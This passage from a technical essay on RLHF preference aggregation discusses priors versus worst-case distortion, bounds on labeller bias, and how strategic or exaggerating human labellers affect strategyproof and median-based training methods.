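If the developer has good evidence that population 2 occurs on only one prompt in ten, A has an expected utility of 0.82, compared with 0.56 for B, the choice with the lowest distortion, and 0.29 for C. Ignoring that evidence and choosing B would therefore lose 0.26 in expected utility. A prior also distinguishes maximal lotteries from the altered rule if it gives some probability to prompts with a clear favourite.

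The harm from a mistaken prior depends on the utilities. A developer who believes that q is 10% when it is really 90% will choose A and get an average of 0.14, when C would have given 0.21. A developer who makes the opposite mistake will choose C and lose 0.53, so in this example too much caution does far more harm than too much optimism.

Rare failures are harder to handle. Suppose a rule produces a terrible answer on one prompt in 10,000. A test on 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every such case. Even finding one will barely change the average if utilities can't go below 0, because advice that leads to a fatal overdose then counts the same as a useless answer. If the scale allowed a utility of −5,000 for that advice, the same failure rate would lower the average by 0.5. Distortion doesn't solve this problem, since it also assumes utilities between 0 and 1. A developer worried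 about such cases has to change the scale or set a separate limit on severe harm, whichever criterion they use.

Dai and Fleisig suggest averaging over labellers' random errors, since the Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities for them, and taking the worst case over the systematic biases that fit the data, since nothing gives probabilities for those. In their model, a labeller's answers depend on each feature's true importance multiplied by a bias.

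For example, suppose labellers' comparisons imply that extra length is worth 0.6 and avoiding a gender stereotype is worth 0.3. If labellers may overrate length by a factor of up to 3, its true value is between 0.2 and 0.6. More comparisons won't narrow this range, because they reveal only the product of importance and bias. If the developer must choose between a longer answer and one that avoids the stereotype, the worst-case ratios are 1.5 for the longer answer and 2 for the other, so the developer should choose the longer one. If the bias could be as large as 5, the longer answer's ratio would be 2.5 and the choice would change. The developer therefore has to decide how large the bias could be, but doesn't need a full prior.

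### Labellers who answer strategically

The bounds and priors discussed so far assume that labellers answer honestly, according to their true utilities. A labeller who wants to influence the model may do better by misreporting, and the most useful lie depends on the aggregation rule. Changing the rule can therefore change the answers, so a prior estimated under one rule may not describe the answers given under another. Worst-case bounds can also fail when labellers misreport.

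According to Dai and Fleisig, Conitzer and colleagues take an axiomatic approach that emphasises voters' behaviour. The best-known axiom of this kind is strategyproofness, which requires that no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who value responses by weighted features and can answer as if they had different weights. In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, while response b has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises average utility chooses a, which gives each of them 0.5. But if the first labeller answers as though feature 2 had a weight of −1, the method chooses b, which gives the first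 labeller 0.75 and the second nothing.

MaxMin-RLHF is provably open to manipulation as well. Another method maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. In one constructed case, a single strategic labeller reduces that method's average utility from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The labeller disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

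Requiring strategyproofness also limits the average utility a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average. They turn the training problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Picking the voter at random doesn't improve the guarantee. If 100 labellers each value a different response at 1, and all value the same second choice at 0.99, following a random labeller gives an average of 0.01, while the shared second choice would give 0.99. With 1,000 labellers, the limit is 0.1% of the best average, whereas maximal lotteries guarantee 43% at β = 4.6 when everyone is honest.

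### The median and its cost

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. A model could, for example, become briefer without becoming less friendly. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate set of weights to each labeller's answers by maximum likelihood and puts a margin of error around each set. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

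The median limits what a labeller can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five labellers have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on brevity. If the last one falsely reports a weight of 9, the mean rises from 0.38 to 2.0, but the median stays at 0.3. This labeller can move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.3, which makes the model less brief. Because the weights are estimates, a labeller may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller if the comparisons cover the full range of policies.

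The shortfall in average utility, for d features, k labellers and n comparisons each, is at most of order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median in place of the mean, and the second from errors in the estimated weights. To stop the second term from growing when the number of labellers doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each. That is a poor fit for datasets in which many people each give a few answers.

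The first term also depends on the distribution of preferences, because it can vanish only if the median weight approaches the mean as the group grows. This happens when preferences are symmetric, but not in the Pell Grant example. With the earlier utilities and 45% of users wanting the information, the mean favours including it, but the median favours leaving it out, however many labellers take part. A rule that ignores exaggeration this way also ignores some people who really do care more.

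### Noise gives labellers room to exaggerate

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar conflict within RLHF. They consider a model that chooses randomly between two options, with probabilities that depend on the fitted scores. If the mix of questions is the same in training and use, each person's expected utility under RLHF is the same as it would be if a randomly chosen labeller answered each question.

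When labellers never err, each in effect casts a vote on every question, and voting for the option they like less can only make that option more likely. Labellers therefore do best by answering honestly, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as answers become deterministic. If every labeller has the same weight on every question, that rule is random dictatorship.

Noisy answers change the incentives because labellers can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers x might honestly pick it in 60% of repeated comparisons. Always picking x pushes the model further towards it, raising x's probability by 0.04 percentage points if there are 1,000 equally weighted labellers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that stronger exaggeration always helps the labeller more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

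If everyone exaggerates, RLHF becomes random dictatorship, and the answers no longer contain information about how much people care. The finite distortion bounds for Borda and maximal lotteries depend on that information, so a developer who relies on these bounds needs reason to believe that labellers are not trying to influence the result.

The result for error-free labellers also doesn't cover RLHF without a KL limit, because labellers can manipulate the Borda rule even when there is no noise. In the earlier example where 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, Borda picks B. If just over a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, A wins.

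Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are many possible responses and the output is a scoring function instead of a single winner. They cite work on binary classification in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially. In the construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a single labeller ruins the result, but this is a worst case. Neither finding measures how labellers of language-model responses behave. The size of the labelling team also matters, because if five people supply equal shares of the comparisons, each controls 20% of the data without coordinating with anyone.
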